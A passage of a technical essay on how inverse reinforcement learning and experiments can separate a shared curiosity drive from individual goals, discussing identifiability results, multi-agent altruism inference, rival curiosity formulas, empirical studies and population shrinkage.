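where θ is the same in every task and R is the reward of that task. In the notation of the table, Ann's θ is D + A_Ann and R is T_j. The observer knows R but not θ. With a self-driving car, for example, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers the courtesies that apply to all driving, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. Both parts depend only on the state, and the person always behaves optimally.

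If the observer can choose the tasks, they can find θ by binary search. In every state, the person can either stay for good or move permanently to a reference state with a reward of 0. They stay if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leave if it is negative. Suppose θ is 0.3 in some state, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

| Task | R chosen by the observer | θ + R | Person | Remaining range for θ |
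|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each task halves the range, so ten tasks are enough to estimate θ to within 0.001. In general, the number of tasks needed for an accuracy of ε is proportional to log(1/ε). It doesn't depend on the number of states, because the observer can set a different R in each state and each demonstration shows what the person does from every state, so a single task narrows the range for all of them at once.

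The search depends on the person never making a mistake. In the third task they are nearly indifferent between staying and leaving. If they left by accident, the observer would conclude that θ was between 0 and 0.25, and further tasks could not raise the estimate above 0.25. With real people, the observer would have to repeat each task and measure how often the person stays.

Known task rewards also give θ a unit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) varied only the environment, as a psychologist might rebuild a maze to find out what a mouse wants. It too needed only a logarithmic number of experiments. But rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places produce the same optimal behaviour in every maze as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the scale stayed unknown. When the observer adds known amounts to the reward, θ has the same units as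 those amounts, and only a constant added to every state remains undetermined. The known task reward is an anchor, which is a measurement, manipulation or outside assumption that fixes how a total reward divides.

This anchor works only if the observer knows how much the person cares about the task. *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics* (Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) proposes an observational form of repeated IRL for robots that must learn a user's long-term, task-independent preferences with incomplete information. A robot in someone's home could hardly assume that the user values every task exactly as the robot's designer does.

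If the total reward is θ + wR, where w is an unknown weight, the person switches from staying to leaving at R = −θ/w. The binary search finds this value of R. A person with θ = 0.3 and w = 1 switches at −0.3, and so does a person with θ = 0.6 and w = 2. Optimal behaviour therefore determines θ only relative to w.

Soft-optimal behaviour reveals more, because it shows how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose the firm pays a bonus of 2 for each new supplier and workers prefer the new supplier by 3 in log-odds. The firm then doubles the bonus to 4, and the preference rises to 4. If the effect is linear, each unit of bonus adds 0.5, so the original bonus accounted for 1 of the original 3 and everything else for 2. The observer did not need to know the bonus's weight in advance, but did have to assume that a larger bonus leaves everything else unchanged.

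"Everything else" may include motives other than curiosity. Ann may hope for a promotion and believe that trying new suppliers gets her noticed. If this adds 1 to her preference whatever the bonus, her remaining 2 is 1 from ambition and 1 from curiosity, and raising the bonus further would not separate them. The same is true in the binary search, where a θ of 0.3 could be 0.1 from curiosity and 0.2 from ambition, and every row of the table would stay the same.

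Amin and colleagues count health, financial well-being and respect for the law among a person's intrinsic goals, so they use "intrinsic" for anything the person brings to every task. That is reasonable for their purpose, because an assistant acting on Ann's behalf should consider both her ambition and her curiosity and doesn't need to separate them.

### When the observer cannot choose the tasks

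Most people's tasks come from employers, families and circumstances. Amin and colleagues model this case as a game in which nature, possibly an adversary, picks every task and an artificial agent proposes a policy for it. If the policy's value to the person is more than ε below that of their own best policy, the person counts it as a mistake and demonstrates what they would have done.

There is no general guarantee that θ can be identified here. If Ann's assistant has to order from the same suppliers under the same rules every day, it needs at most one correction, on the first day, and can then copy her forever without learning any more about θ than ordinary IRL would have.

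What Amin and colleagues can guarantee is a limit on the number of mistakes. With d unknown values in θ, their algorithm makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

of them, however nature picks the tasks. For three unknown values and ε = 0.1, that is 101 mistakes.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidates for θ in the shape of an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball in d dimensions, and acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the true θ. The proof follows what happens to the volume of this set:

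1. When the agent makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the agent's under the true θ. It was not better under the centre, or the agent would have chosen it.
2. The task reward is the same in both comparisons, so the disagreement must come from the difference between θ and the centre. The demonstration therefore shows on which side of a plane through the centre θ lies.
3. The algorithm discards the candidates on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. This leaves at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) of the previous volume, a fall of about 12% when d is 3.
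4. The algorithm never discards a candidate within ε/2 of θ in every component, so the volume cannot shrink indefinitely.

Dividing the total possible reduction in log-volume by the reduction per mistake gives the bound.

Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The adversary tests one component of θ at a time and sets the task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. This is the same binary search as before, but with separate tasks for each component. If the person provides single trajectories instead of complete policies, the guarantee weakens by a factor of roughly 1/ε². Each demonstration must then begin in the state where the agent went wrong, because a run from the start might never reach that state.

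If the agent could no longer make a mistake in any conceivable task, its estimate of θ would be within ε of the truth. But the agent cannot choose the tasks needed to reach that point, and a long run without mistakes may only mean that the tasks are all alike. Similarly, a researcher who observed people for years in a stable job could learn to predict their work very well and still know little about θ.

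Amin and colleagues also consider an observer who can set the task rewards but cannot change the environment. This approach works only if different policies lead to sufficiently different patterns of state visits. If nothing the person does affects how often something happens, no choice of task reward can reveal how much they value it.

### Changing the environment

An observer who knows nothing about the task reward can still learn from changes in the outcomes of actions. In the two-state workplace, one record was consistent with an exploration premium of 3, 0 or 5.12. Rearranging the job so that every choice in *fresh* leads back to *fresh* would show which value is right, because the worker's preference there would then equal the premium.

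Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition under which two environments settle the matter. It follows from the recipe of Cao and colleagues, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy and an unknown value function v. Behaviour in each environment gives one such expression:

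R(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)

R(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

The reward is the same in both, so the right-hand sides must be equal. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k linear equations for the 2n unknown values in v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so the reward can be identified only up to a constant. This is possible exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it has 2n − 1 linearly independent rows.

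With γ = 0.9, the matrix for the two workplace arrangements is as follows. As in Rolland and colleagues' work, it omits the minus sign from the coefficients of v₂, which does not affect the rank.

| State and action | v₁(fresh) | v₁(informed) | v₂(fresh) | v₂(informed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh, unexplored option | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| fresh, familiar option | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| informed, unexplored option | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |
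| informed, familiar option | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical and the other rows are independent, so the rank is 3. The condition holds because 3 = 2 × 2 − 1.

The rank condition is often easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, all of which had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, changing how often moves went astray was enough. The environments can even be the same if the demonstrators discount the future differently and their actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the workplace, someone who cared little about the future would still try new options out of curiosity, but would have less reason to try them to gain information for later.

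The observer also needs to know the transition probabilities accurately. Small errors can make a matrix appear to have full rank when the true matrix does not, so Rolland and colleagues derive a stricter test that allows for these errors. Roughly, two environments count as different only if they differ by more than the observer's uncertainty about them.

All the experts in the paper have exactly the same reward, so "experts" in its title means many environments, not many people with different motives. Rolland and colleagues point out that observing a single person in each of the environments would work equally well.

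Applying their method to people with different goals can give a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly. Suppose Ann works under the original arrangement and prefers the new option by 3, entirely for its own sake. Ben works under the rearranged job and prefers it by 1, also for its own sake. An observer who assumes that they have the same reward would infer from Ben's choices that the exploration premium is 1. To explain why Ann's preference is larger, the observer would then have to conclude that being informed is worth 2.22 more than being in *fresh*, or 2 after discounting. But neither of them values being informed, so the observer has mistaken a difference between their goals for a motive they share.

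Observing the same person in both environments avoids this error but does not separate the drive from a constant goal. If Ann's curiosity is worth 2 and both arrangements pay her a bonus worth 1 for each new option, her preference in the rearranged job is 3. The rank condition holds and the method correctly estimates an exploration premium of 3, but 1 of that 3 is the bonus. The equations contain only total rewards, so no set of environments can reveal the bonus if they all include it.

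Rolland and colleagues also prove that even the total reward cannot always be identified. A variable is exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the person's actions or anything else in the environment. The weather is an example. If a state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. Adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the weather leaves behaviour the same in every environment, because the person collects that amount whatever they do. Their choices therefore cannot show how much they enjoy sunshine.

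An observer cannot infer a reward from choices if it is the same for every action, and this matters more for some drives than others. Adding such a reward does not change the extra reward for trying something new. But if colleagues' approval of a worker rises and falls regardless of what the worker does, an observer cannot tell from the worker's choices how much they value it. The observer would have to find situations in which the worker's actions can earn or lose that approval.

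In a simulation of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random, the matrix for two environments had rank 552, far short of the 799 needed. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, namely output, remaining capital and investment. With that assumption, the weights became exactly identifiable. (They also show that a reward can remain unidentified and still predict behaviour correctly in some new environments, which is enough for a forecaster.)

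### Changing the partner

Other people are part of anyone's environment, so changing who someone deals with is another way to vary conditions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. One poacher might value a site at 4 when it is unguarded and −2 when it is guarded, while another values it at 2 and 0. If the ranger guards the site half of the time, both poachers value it at 1 on average, so they behave identically while the ranger keeps to this pattern. If the ranger guards it only a quarter of the time, their average values become 2.5 and 1.5, and their behaviour differs.

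The paper proves that in some games, a leader who observes responses to only one fixed strategy may be unable to find a good strategy, no matter how many responses it observes. Its algorithm therefore picks the strategies that should draw the most informative responses. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm did about as well as or better than the alternatives, some of which learned from a game already in equilibrium.

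New partners can also help to separate two motives within one person. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, each member i of a group has a reward of their own, r_i, and gives some weight λ_i to the rewards of the others:

total reward of i = r_i + λ_i × (average of the others' own rewards)

Someone with λ = 0 is indifferent to the others, someone with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about their own, and someone with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

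Suppose Ann works in a kitchen and can pass an ingredient to her partner instead of using it herself. Passing lowers her own reward by c and raises her partner's by x. If she gives her partner's reward a weight of λ relative to her own, her log-odds of passing are λx − c. When she works with Ben, who gains 2, she is indifferent. She might disregard his reward and lose nothing by passing (λ = 0, c = 0), or weight his reward equally with her own and lose 2 by passing (λ = 1, c = 2). When she works with Cara, who gains 6, her log-odds of passing are 2. The extra gain of 4 raised her log-odds by 2, so λ is 0.5 and c is 1.

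In practice, the observer has to use Ben's and Cara's choices to infer what they gain, and those choices also depend on their regard for Ann. The paper proves that this joint problem has a solution when there is one more person than a group can hold, each person appears in at least two groups, and their partners behave differently enough to satisfy a rank condition like that of Rolland and colleagues. Under these conditions, every λ is identified exactly and every r up to a constant, and three cooks who work in pairs need only three shifts.

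A change in Ann's λ could go undetected only if something else offset its effect on her choices. Her value function cannot offset it, because the rank condition allows that function to shift only by a constant. A change in her own reward would have to offset it in every group at once, but the others' contribution differs from group to group. Rescaling the others' rewards would change their own observed choices.

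Recovering the split this way depends heavily on two of the paper's assumptions, that people know one another's rewards and that λ is the same towards everybody. If Ann's λ can differ between colleagues, her choices also fit c = 0, with λ = 0 towards Ben and λ = 1/3 towards Cara.

The experiments used simulated agents, and every method received the same total number of demonstrations. One set of experiments used random three-player games with 512 states, where four agents formed four different groups. The other used a kitchen with 3,420 states, based on the video game *Overcooked*, where two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef got a reward for cooking soup, one for delivering it and one for both, and all three had a λ between −0.25 and 0. Errors in the table are scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

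| Quantity estimated | Main method, several groups | Main method, one group | Best earlier method, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard for others (λ), random games | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.855 |
| Regard for others (λ), kitchen | 0.008 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Own rewards (r), kitchen | 0.016 | 0.225 | 0.330 |

Spreading the same amount of observation over several groups reduced the errors by a factor of 9 to 15. This is the clearest evidence that varying conditions can separate motives that look alike in a single condition.

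However, some of the accuracy did not come from observing several groups. The paper's second method assumes from the start that the group is in equilibrium. In the random games, its error for λ was 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one. According to the paper's theory, a single group does not identify the rewards, so the low error with one group is presumably due in part to assumptions that happened to suit the simulation, such as the prior and the known limits on rewards. In a separate check, both methods did badly when the prior on rewards was very narrow or very wide. With a nearly flat prior, their estimates of people's own rewards were no better than guessing. Unlimited data would identify these rewards, but with the available data the estimates still depended on the prior.

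Private goals that stay constant can be mistaken for enjoyment of a task or for kindness. If the restaurant pays a chef for each soup delivered, on every shift and with every partner, the payment becomes part of r, and the chef appears to enjoy delivering soup. If it instead pays each chef a tenth of the value of their partner's rewards, λ rises by 0.1 and the chef appears kinder. A wish for approval could have the same effect if partners thank a chef in proportion to how much they benefit. The theorem identifies how much weight a person gives to others' rewards but not why they give it.

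The model also divides motives differently from R_i = D + G_i. It separates each person's regard for themselves from their regard for others, and both parts differ between people. To get a shared drive from it, an analyst would again have to choose a convention for how much of everyone's λ is common, such as the average.

### Goals that go wherever the person goes

After subtracting the known task rewards, the remainders for Ann, Ben and Cara were 3, 4 and 2. The shared drive could be 3, with constant goals of 0, 1 and −1, or 0, with constant goals of 3, 4 and 2. Varying the conditions lets the observer remove the parts of the remainder known to have changed, but it doesn't resolve the shift ambiguity between the drive and any goals that stay the same.

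How much this matters depends on how many goals are constant across situations. Some goals end, as when a sales target expires or a traveller arrives. Others apply only in one setting. If someone looks for novelty in their work, holidays and reading, a bonus at work is a poor explanation. The less related the situations are, the fewer individual goals could plausibly be present in all of them, so varying the situations can make a large constant goal unlikely, though it cannot rule it out.

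Curiosity is a hard case for this reply because information is useful for almost any long-term aim. Someone who wants to be rich, respected or prepared has a reason to explore in nearly every situation, even when exploring brings no immediate benefit. If the observer's model ignores what happens after each task, the benefit the person expects later from the information will look like a constant reward for exploring now. Modelling a longer stretch of the person's life would help, but the observer would then have to know how the person expects to use the information.

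A more practical remedy is to identify a suspected constant goal and change it. Suppose Ann moves to a department that promotes people strictly by seniority, and her remainder falls from 3 to 2. If nothing else changed, her hope of promotion was worth 1. The observer has in effect moved one goal out of A_Ann and into the known part of the reward, and can repeat this for every goal they think of and are able to vary. The last remainder still includes the goals that nobody thought of. (Experiments that try to change the drive itself while leaving goals alone approach the problem from the other side.)

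The drive also has to stay constant while everything else varies, but it is not obvious what staying constant means. Amin and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same states, so θ(s) has the same meaning in each task. A new supplier and a new piece of software are different states, and the observer can't infer the reward for one from the reward for the other. Their results carry over if the reward is a weighted sum of features that all the tasks share, and the limit on mistakes then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Novelty could be one of those features, but the observer would first have to decide how novel each option is and how many trials it takes for that novelty to wear off.

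## Taking the form of the drive from psychology

An observer who doesn't know the workers' goals cannot tell from their choices how novel each option is or how quickly its novelty wears off. Psychologists can study curiosity in settings where people have no bonus to earn, and the observer can then assume that their findings hold in the workplace. People who favour this approach accept that separating curiosity from goals requires an assumption, but they want it to be supported by evidence from outside the data it helps to interpret.

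### Assumptions with outside support

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose a similar approach for AI systems that learn human values by IRL. Such a system needs a rough initial idea of what people value, which they would take from affective neuroscience, the study of how emotions arise in the brain. They use Panksepp and Biven's taxonomy of seven emotional systems common to all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. The evidence for these systems comes from animal behaviour and brain anatomy, so it does not depend on anyone's choice of supplier. Sarma and Hay expect a system with a better starting point to learn from fewer examples, and so to do less harm while it learns.

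Their proposal is still far from a value for D, since it contains no reward formula and does not treat the shared systems as a term to add to each person's goals. Sarma and Hay think people's goals grow out of those systems through human cognition and thousands of years of culture. The seeking system, which drives exploration, also serves the other six, as when a mother looks for food for her young. So an observer could use the taxonomy to justify including a drive to explore, but not to tell how much of a worker's exploration is for its own sake. A later paper on the same programme, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), also acknowledges "major controversies within these fields".

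In *Determining informative priors for cognitive models*, Lee and Vanpaemel (2018) argue that a prior should contain whatever researchers already know about the psychological quantities that a cognitive model's parameters represent, such as the rate of forgetting. They argue that a vague prior discards this knowledge. In a model of memory, for instance, researchers can draw on the theoretical requirement that the chance of recalling an item falls over time, the logical requirement that it stays between 0 and 1, and estimates from earlier experiments of how fast it falls.

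Lee and Vanpaemel respond to the objection that such priors are subjective by arguing that the rest of the model is also made of assumptions. They quote the econometrician Leamer, who suspected that priors made him uncomfortable mostly because hardly anyone used them. He was comfortable assuming normally distributed errors, an assumption that was no better supported but very common.

They also recommend checking what a prior predicts before using it. For example, a modeller might try to be neutral by giving a workforce's preference for the new supplier a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. This prior predicts that in half of all workforces, the odds will favour one option by more than 850 to 1, which few people familiar with how suppliers are chosen would believe.

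A sensible range for the strength of curiosity would improve the estimates in the earlier examples, but the split between curiosity and the workers' own goals would still depend on the prior, no matter how many workers the observer studied. A formula for how curiosity changes with experience can help more than a range can.

### How a formula fixes the split

Suppose psychologists have established that the reward for novelty is proportional to one over the square root of the number of times a person has tried something. The familiar supplier has been around so long that its novelty is negligible. If the goal contributes a constant g, a worker's preference for the new supplier on the nth try is

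β/√n + g

where β is the strength of curiosity. The observer finds a preference of 3 on the first try and 2 on the fourth. The goal is the same both times, so the fall of 1 must come from curiosity. This gives β(1 − 1/2) = 1, so β is 2 and g is 1.

| Try | Curiosity | Goal | Total preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4th | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16th | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100th | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

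The shift ambiguity disappears here, because the formula only allows changes to the drive that are proportional to 1/√n, while the goal can only change by a constant. Zero is the only shift that meets both conditions.

Unlike a prior on the size of the drive, this assumption can also be tested. The first two measurements determine β and g, and the formula then predicts a preference of 1.5 on the 16th try. If the observer measures 2.5 instead, something in the model is wrong.

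Pooling workers' records also becomes useful again. Each worker meets a given supplier for the first time only once, so one person's record contains very little information about first tries. If 1,000 workers with the same preferences each make one choice at the first stage and one at the fourth, the standard error of the estimate of β is about 0.36. With 100,000 workers, it is about 0.04. Unlike in the earlier examples, the uncertainty about the drive keeps shrinking as the observer adds workers.

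The exact formula matters less when records are long. If curiosity falls as 1/n, the same preferences of 3 and 2 give a β of 1.33 and a goal of 1.67. If it halves with every try, they give 1.14 and 1.86. For the ninth try, the earlier formula predicts a preference of 1.67, while these two predict 1.81 and 1.86. Even if the observer knew the preferences of 3 and 2 exactly, it would take about 1,400 choices at that stage to distinguish the earlier formula from 1/n with reasonable confidence. In all three versions, though, the preference eventually settles at g, so an observer who can wait long enough only needs to assume that curiosity fades completely and the goal does not fade.

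Either part of that assumption could be false. People may permanently enjoy having more than one supplier, and the model would count this enjoyment as part of the goal. Goals can also fade, as when a bonus applies only to the first few orders. The worker might also want to find out whether the new supplier is cheaper, to meet a target. Uncertainty about a supplier's average price falls roughly as 1/√n, so the value of resolving it could fade much as curiosity does, and the model would count that value as curiosity.

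The calculation also assumes that workers consider only the immediate reward. A worker who looks ahead would realise that each try uses up some novelty. The observer could allow for this by using long-run values, but would then have to know how heavily the worker discounts the future.

### Rival formulas for curiosity

Psychology does not offer a single formula. Researchers have proposed several, which fall into a few families.

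The square-root rule belongs to the novelty family, which rewards whatever a person has encountered least. Another family rewards information. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) describes how researchers came to define curiosity as a drive to maximise expected information gain, the amount by which a person expects an observation to reduce their uncertainty. Suppose a new supplier is on time either 90% or 10% of the time, with the two rates equally likely. The first order gives an average of 0.53 bits of information about the supplier's reliability. If it arrives on time, the next gives an average of only 0.21 bits. An order from a supplier that the worker knows to be late at random half of the time gives no such information, however new the supplier is.

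Learning progress rewards activities at which a person is getting better. Someone motivated by it would ignore both what they have mastered and what they can't learn. Empowerment rewards influence over what happens next. In its original form, it measures how much information a person's actions carry about the resulting states. Empowerment is 3 bits if eight actions reliably lead to eight different states, and 0 if they all lead to the same state.

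These formulas can lead to different conclusions from the same record. In the next table, a worker has tried two tasks, one that can be learned and one where success is random. The table shows preferences relative to a routine task the worker mastered long ago. One analyst assumes a novelty reward of 2/√n, and another assumes a reward of 5 times the change in the worker's success rate.

| | Learnable task | Random task |
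|---|---|---|
| Times tried | 16 | 4 |
| Success rate, earlier and recent | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total preference | 1 | 1 |
| Curiosity, novelty formula | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goal, novelty formula | 0.5 | 0 |
| Curiosity, learning-progress formula | 1.5 | 0 |
| Goal, learning-progress formula | −0.5 | 1 |

The first analyst concludes that the worker's goals favour the learnable task and are neutral about the random one. The second concludes that they count against the learnable task and favour the random one. Both analysts explain the worker's preferences exactly.

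Researchers also disagree within families. *The Curious U* (2025), which compares theories of curiosity, notes that learning progress has no standard definition and that several mechanisms could count as versions of it. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that both rises and falls in performance should make people curious, and calls for new experiments to distinguish between the existing interpretations. If the worker's success rate dropped from 0.8 to 0.6, the absolute version of the formula above would add 1 to the preference for the task and the signed version would subtract 1, so the inferred goals would differ by 2.

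In some theories, curiosity depends on goals. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes Loewenstein's "information gap" account, in which curiosity arises when someone notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. What a person wants to know may depend on their current goal, in which case the drive would change with the goal.

### Choosing what to learn

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people follow learning progress. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, players picked a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and found out whether they were right. In three families, the monsters' appearance predicted their preferences, by rules that differed in difficulty. In the fourth,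 the preferences were random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players made 250 free choices.

All participants received $1 regardless of performance, so they had little financial reason to prefer one family. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, which gave this group a goal that the researchers knew. The others could play as they liked.

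The model gives each activity a value of

w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

where PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the absolute difference between the proportions in the earlier and later parts of those turns. A softmax turns the values into choice probabilities. Ten and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each person, leaving out 17 who had not mastered any family.

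The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people who expected a test and 74% of the others, as measured by AIC, which penalises extra parameters. Its average AIC was 492, compared with 693 for random choice (lower is better). These figures imply that the model typically assigned a probability of about 0.38 to the family a person chose, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. So learning progress helps to predict people's choices, but most of the variation in them remains unexplained.

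The effect of the instructions is more relevant to separating drives from goals. Ten and colleagues scaled each person's two weights to compare their relative importance. The average weight on being correct was 0.26 among people who played as they liked and −0.23 among those who expected a test, who accepted more errors in order to learn. The average weight on learning progress was 0.08 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. Given the spread of the data, the true difference in this weight is probably between −0.11 and 0.15, so a change as large as the one in the weight on being correct is very unlikely.

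We would expect this if learning progress were a drive that people brought to the game and the instructions changed only their goals. But this interpretation depends on the formula used for the drive. Ten and colleagues mention that designers of artificial agents often use low competence as a stand-in for novelty. An analyst who defined curiosity that way would conclude from the same data that telling people about a test had made them more curious.

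They also tried adding a term for familiarity, the inverse of novelty. Both original terms still mattered, but the researchers left familiarity out of their main model because they considered it circular. In this game, familiarity depends only on a person's past choices. If someone keeps choosing the same monsters, a familiarity term predicts that they will continue but doesn't explain why. The novelty formula in the workplace has a similar weakness, since the visit count is a record of the worker's earlier choices.

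Learning progress and novelty may both drive exploration. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making progress. When they left, expected progress and novelty both influenced which environment they chose next. A model of the drive would then need a weight for each, and estimating those weights would require data in which the two are not perfectly correlated.

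### Empowerment in a creative game

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) compared empowerment with a rule close to the square-root bonus. It used data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who made almost 4.7 million attempts to combine elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and can create up to 720 elements, which they can combine further. The game offers no outside reward.

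Their novelty rule, which they call uncertainty-guided exploration, gives each element a value of

√(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has used that element. After 100 attempts, an unused element is worth 2.15 and one used three times is worth 1.07. The empowerment value of an element is the number of other elements it can help to create. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to one. The two are equally new when they first appear, so only empowerment distinguishes them.

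Players don't know the game's full list of combinations, so Brändle and colleagues used neural networks to estimate what a player would expect. The networks used word meanings and were trained on other parts of the list. They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in explaining the choices, and uncertainty 0.22. Brändle and colleagues could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided exploration from random exploration. Players also strongly preferred elements they had just used, which is the opposite of seeking novelty, but this was partly because unsuccessful elements stayed in the play area.

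A preference for empowerment could also come from individual goals. Suppose 84 players each want to make a different element, and 83 of these elements require a human while one requires an alien. Then 83 players will make a human first. If an analyst pools their choices, the group appears to value empowerment highly, even though each player wants only one element. Pooling was supposed to cancel out individual goals, but here it makes them look like a shared drive.

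Brändle and colleagues recognise that players may set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell or chicken soup, and that these could help to explain the data. Their follow-up experiment does not rule this out. It compared two smaller versions of the game, one with normal names and pictures and the other with meaningless names and scrambled pictures. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 among the 97 people who played the normal version and −0.05 among the 98 who played the scrambled version. But without meaningful names, players can neither guess which elements will be useful nor set themselves goals such as making chicken soup, so the loss of either ability could explain the drop.

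The researchers paid people in these two experiments for creating new elements. The original players were not paid, but the paid players of the normal version behaved much like them. Someone who enjoys discovering elements and someone who wants the money both have reason to make the human first. An observer who did not know about the payment could easily have attributed the paid players' choices to curiosity.

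### Twenty objectives in a simulated fly

Researchers can also build agents with different drives and see which behaves most like an animal. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) did this with fruit flies. It trained 20 versions of a simulated fly, each with a different intrinsic reward based on curiosity, varied experience, or competence, which includes empowerment. All versions had the same body, the same amount of training, and the same seven basic movements, such as turning left or grooming. The paper compared them with nine real flies whose brain activity was recorded as they walked on a ball in the dark.

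The best overall match was a method called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). It assigns each agent a label and rewards the agent for varying its actions and for reaching states from which a classifier can guess the label. The table shows how accurately a statistical model could predict whether a turn would be to the left or right from data recorded 8 to 15 seconds earlier, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

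| | From internal activity | From movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| DIAYN | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity method | 65.4 | 66.3 |

DIAYN's turns were much easier to predict than those of real flies, but the ratio between its two scores was the same as theirs. Never Give Up came closer to the flies' actual scores but not to their ratio, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of similarity measure. Some flies mostly turn left and others right, and DIAYN's agents also reproduced much of this variation. Several other methods, and even untrained agents, had about the right average but varied too little.

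Kutscher and colleagues conclude that average movement statistics and the predictability of behaviour are not enough to choose between the objectives. They also needed the variation between flies and the brain recordings. Their flies were in the dark, with no task and nothing resembling a bonus. Behaviour can at least eliminate poor candidates, since nine of the 20 methods failed on behaviour alone because they produced no turns or turned in only one direction.

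The result also makes individual differences harder to interpret. All the DIAYN agents have the same objective, but one habitually turns left and another right. Someone who fitted R_i = D + G_i to their movements would probably mistake these habits for individual goals, although the habits result from a drive that all the agents share.

### Choosing a formula when goals are unknown

If goals can take any form, we cannot use fit to behaviour to choose between formulas for the drive. This is why both analysts in the earlier table could explain every preference.

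Restricting the goals lets the observer compare the formulas. Suppose the worker's goal for the random task stays constant. After 16 tries, the novelty formula predicts that the preference for this task will have fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the learning-progress formula predicts that it will still be 1. The observer can check which happens. If it falls to 0.5, however, a defender of learning progress can say that the goal changed because the worker got bored of the bonus, and the observer can't rule that out from the record of choices.

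Experimenters are in a better position because they can control the goals. Ten and colleagues used a fixed payment and invented monsters, which nobody had a reason to care about beforehand. A more direct test would be to pay people known amounts for choosing particular families and see which formula gives curiosity the same weight at every payment level. The observer could then use the best formula to estimate the workers' goals.

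That step assumes that curiosity about monsters follows the same rule as curiosity about suppliers. Lee and Vanpaemel describe a study that avoided this kind of assumption by fitting a memory model to half of its participants and using the results to set the priors for the other half. This works for a quantity that the first half's data can identify. It would not solve the problem of separating drive from goal, because a bonus open to the whole workforce would influence both halves.

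## Does a population prior improve estimates from human choices?

In the earlier example of a worker with twenty recorded choices, pooling moved the estimated preference from 1.39 towards the population mean of 3. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It improves estimates for workers who resemble their colleagues and worsens them for workers who don't, so its value depends on how many workers of each kind there are.

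### Whom shrinkage helps

The combined estimate is a weighted average:

c × (own estimate) + (1 − c) × (population mean)

c = population variance / (population variance + error variance)

The error variance, 0.56² or about 0.31, measures how much the worker's own estimate would vary if they repeated the twenty choices. The population variance, 0.5² or 0.25, measures how much workers really differ. So c is 0.44, and the combined estimate is 0.44 × 1.39 + 0.56 × 3, or about 2.28.

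Shrinkage reduces random error because the formula multiplies that error by c. It also introduces a bias equal to 0.56 times the distance between the worker's true preference and the population mean. The table shows the expected squared error for four workers, assuming equal error variance.

| True preference | Own choices only | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
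| 2 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.30 |

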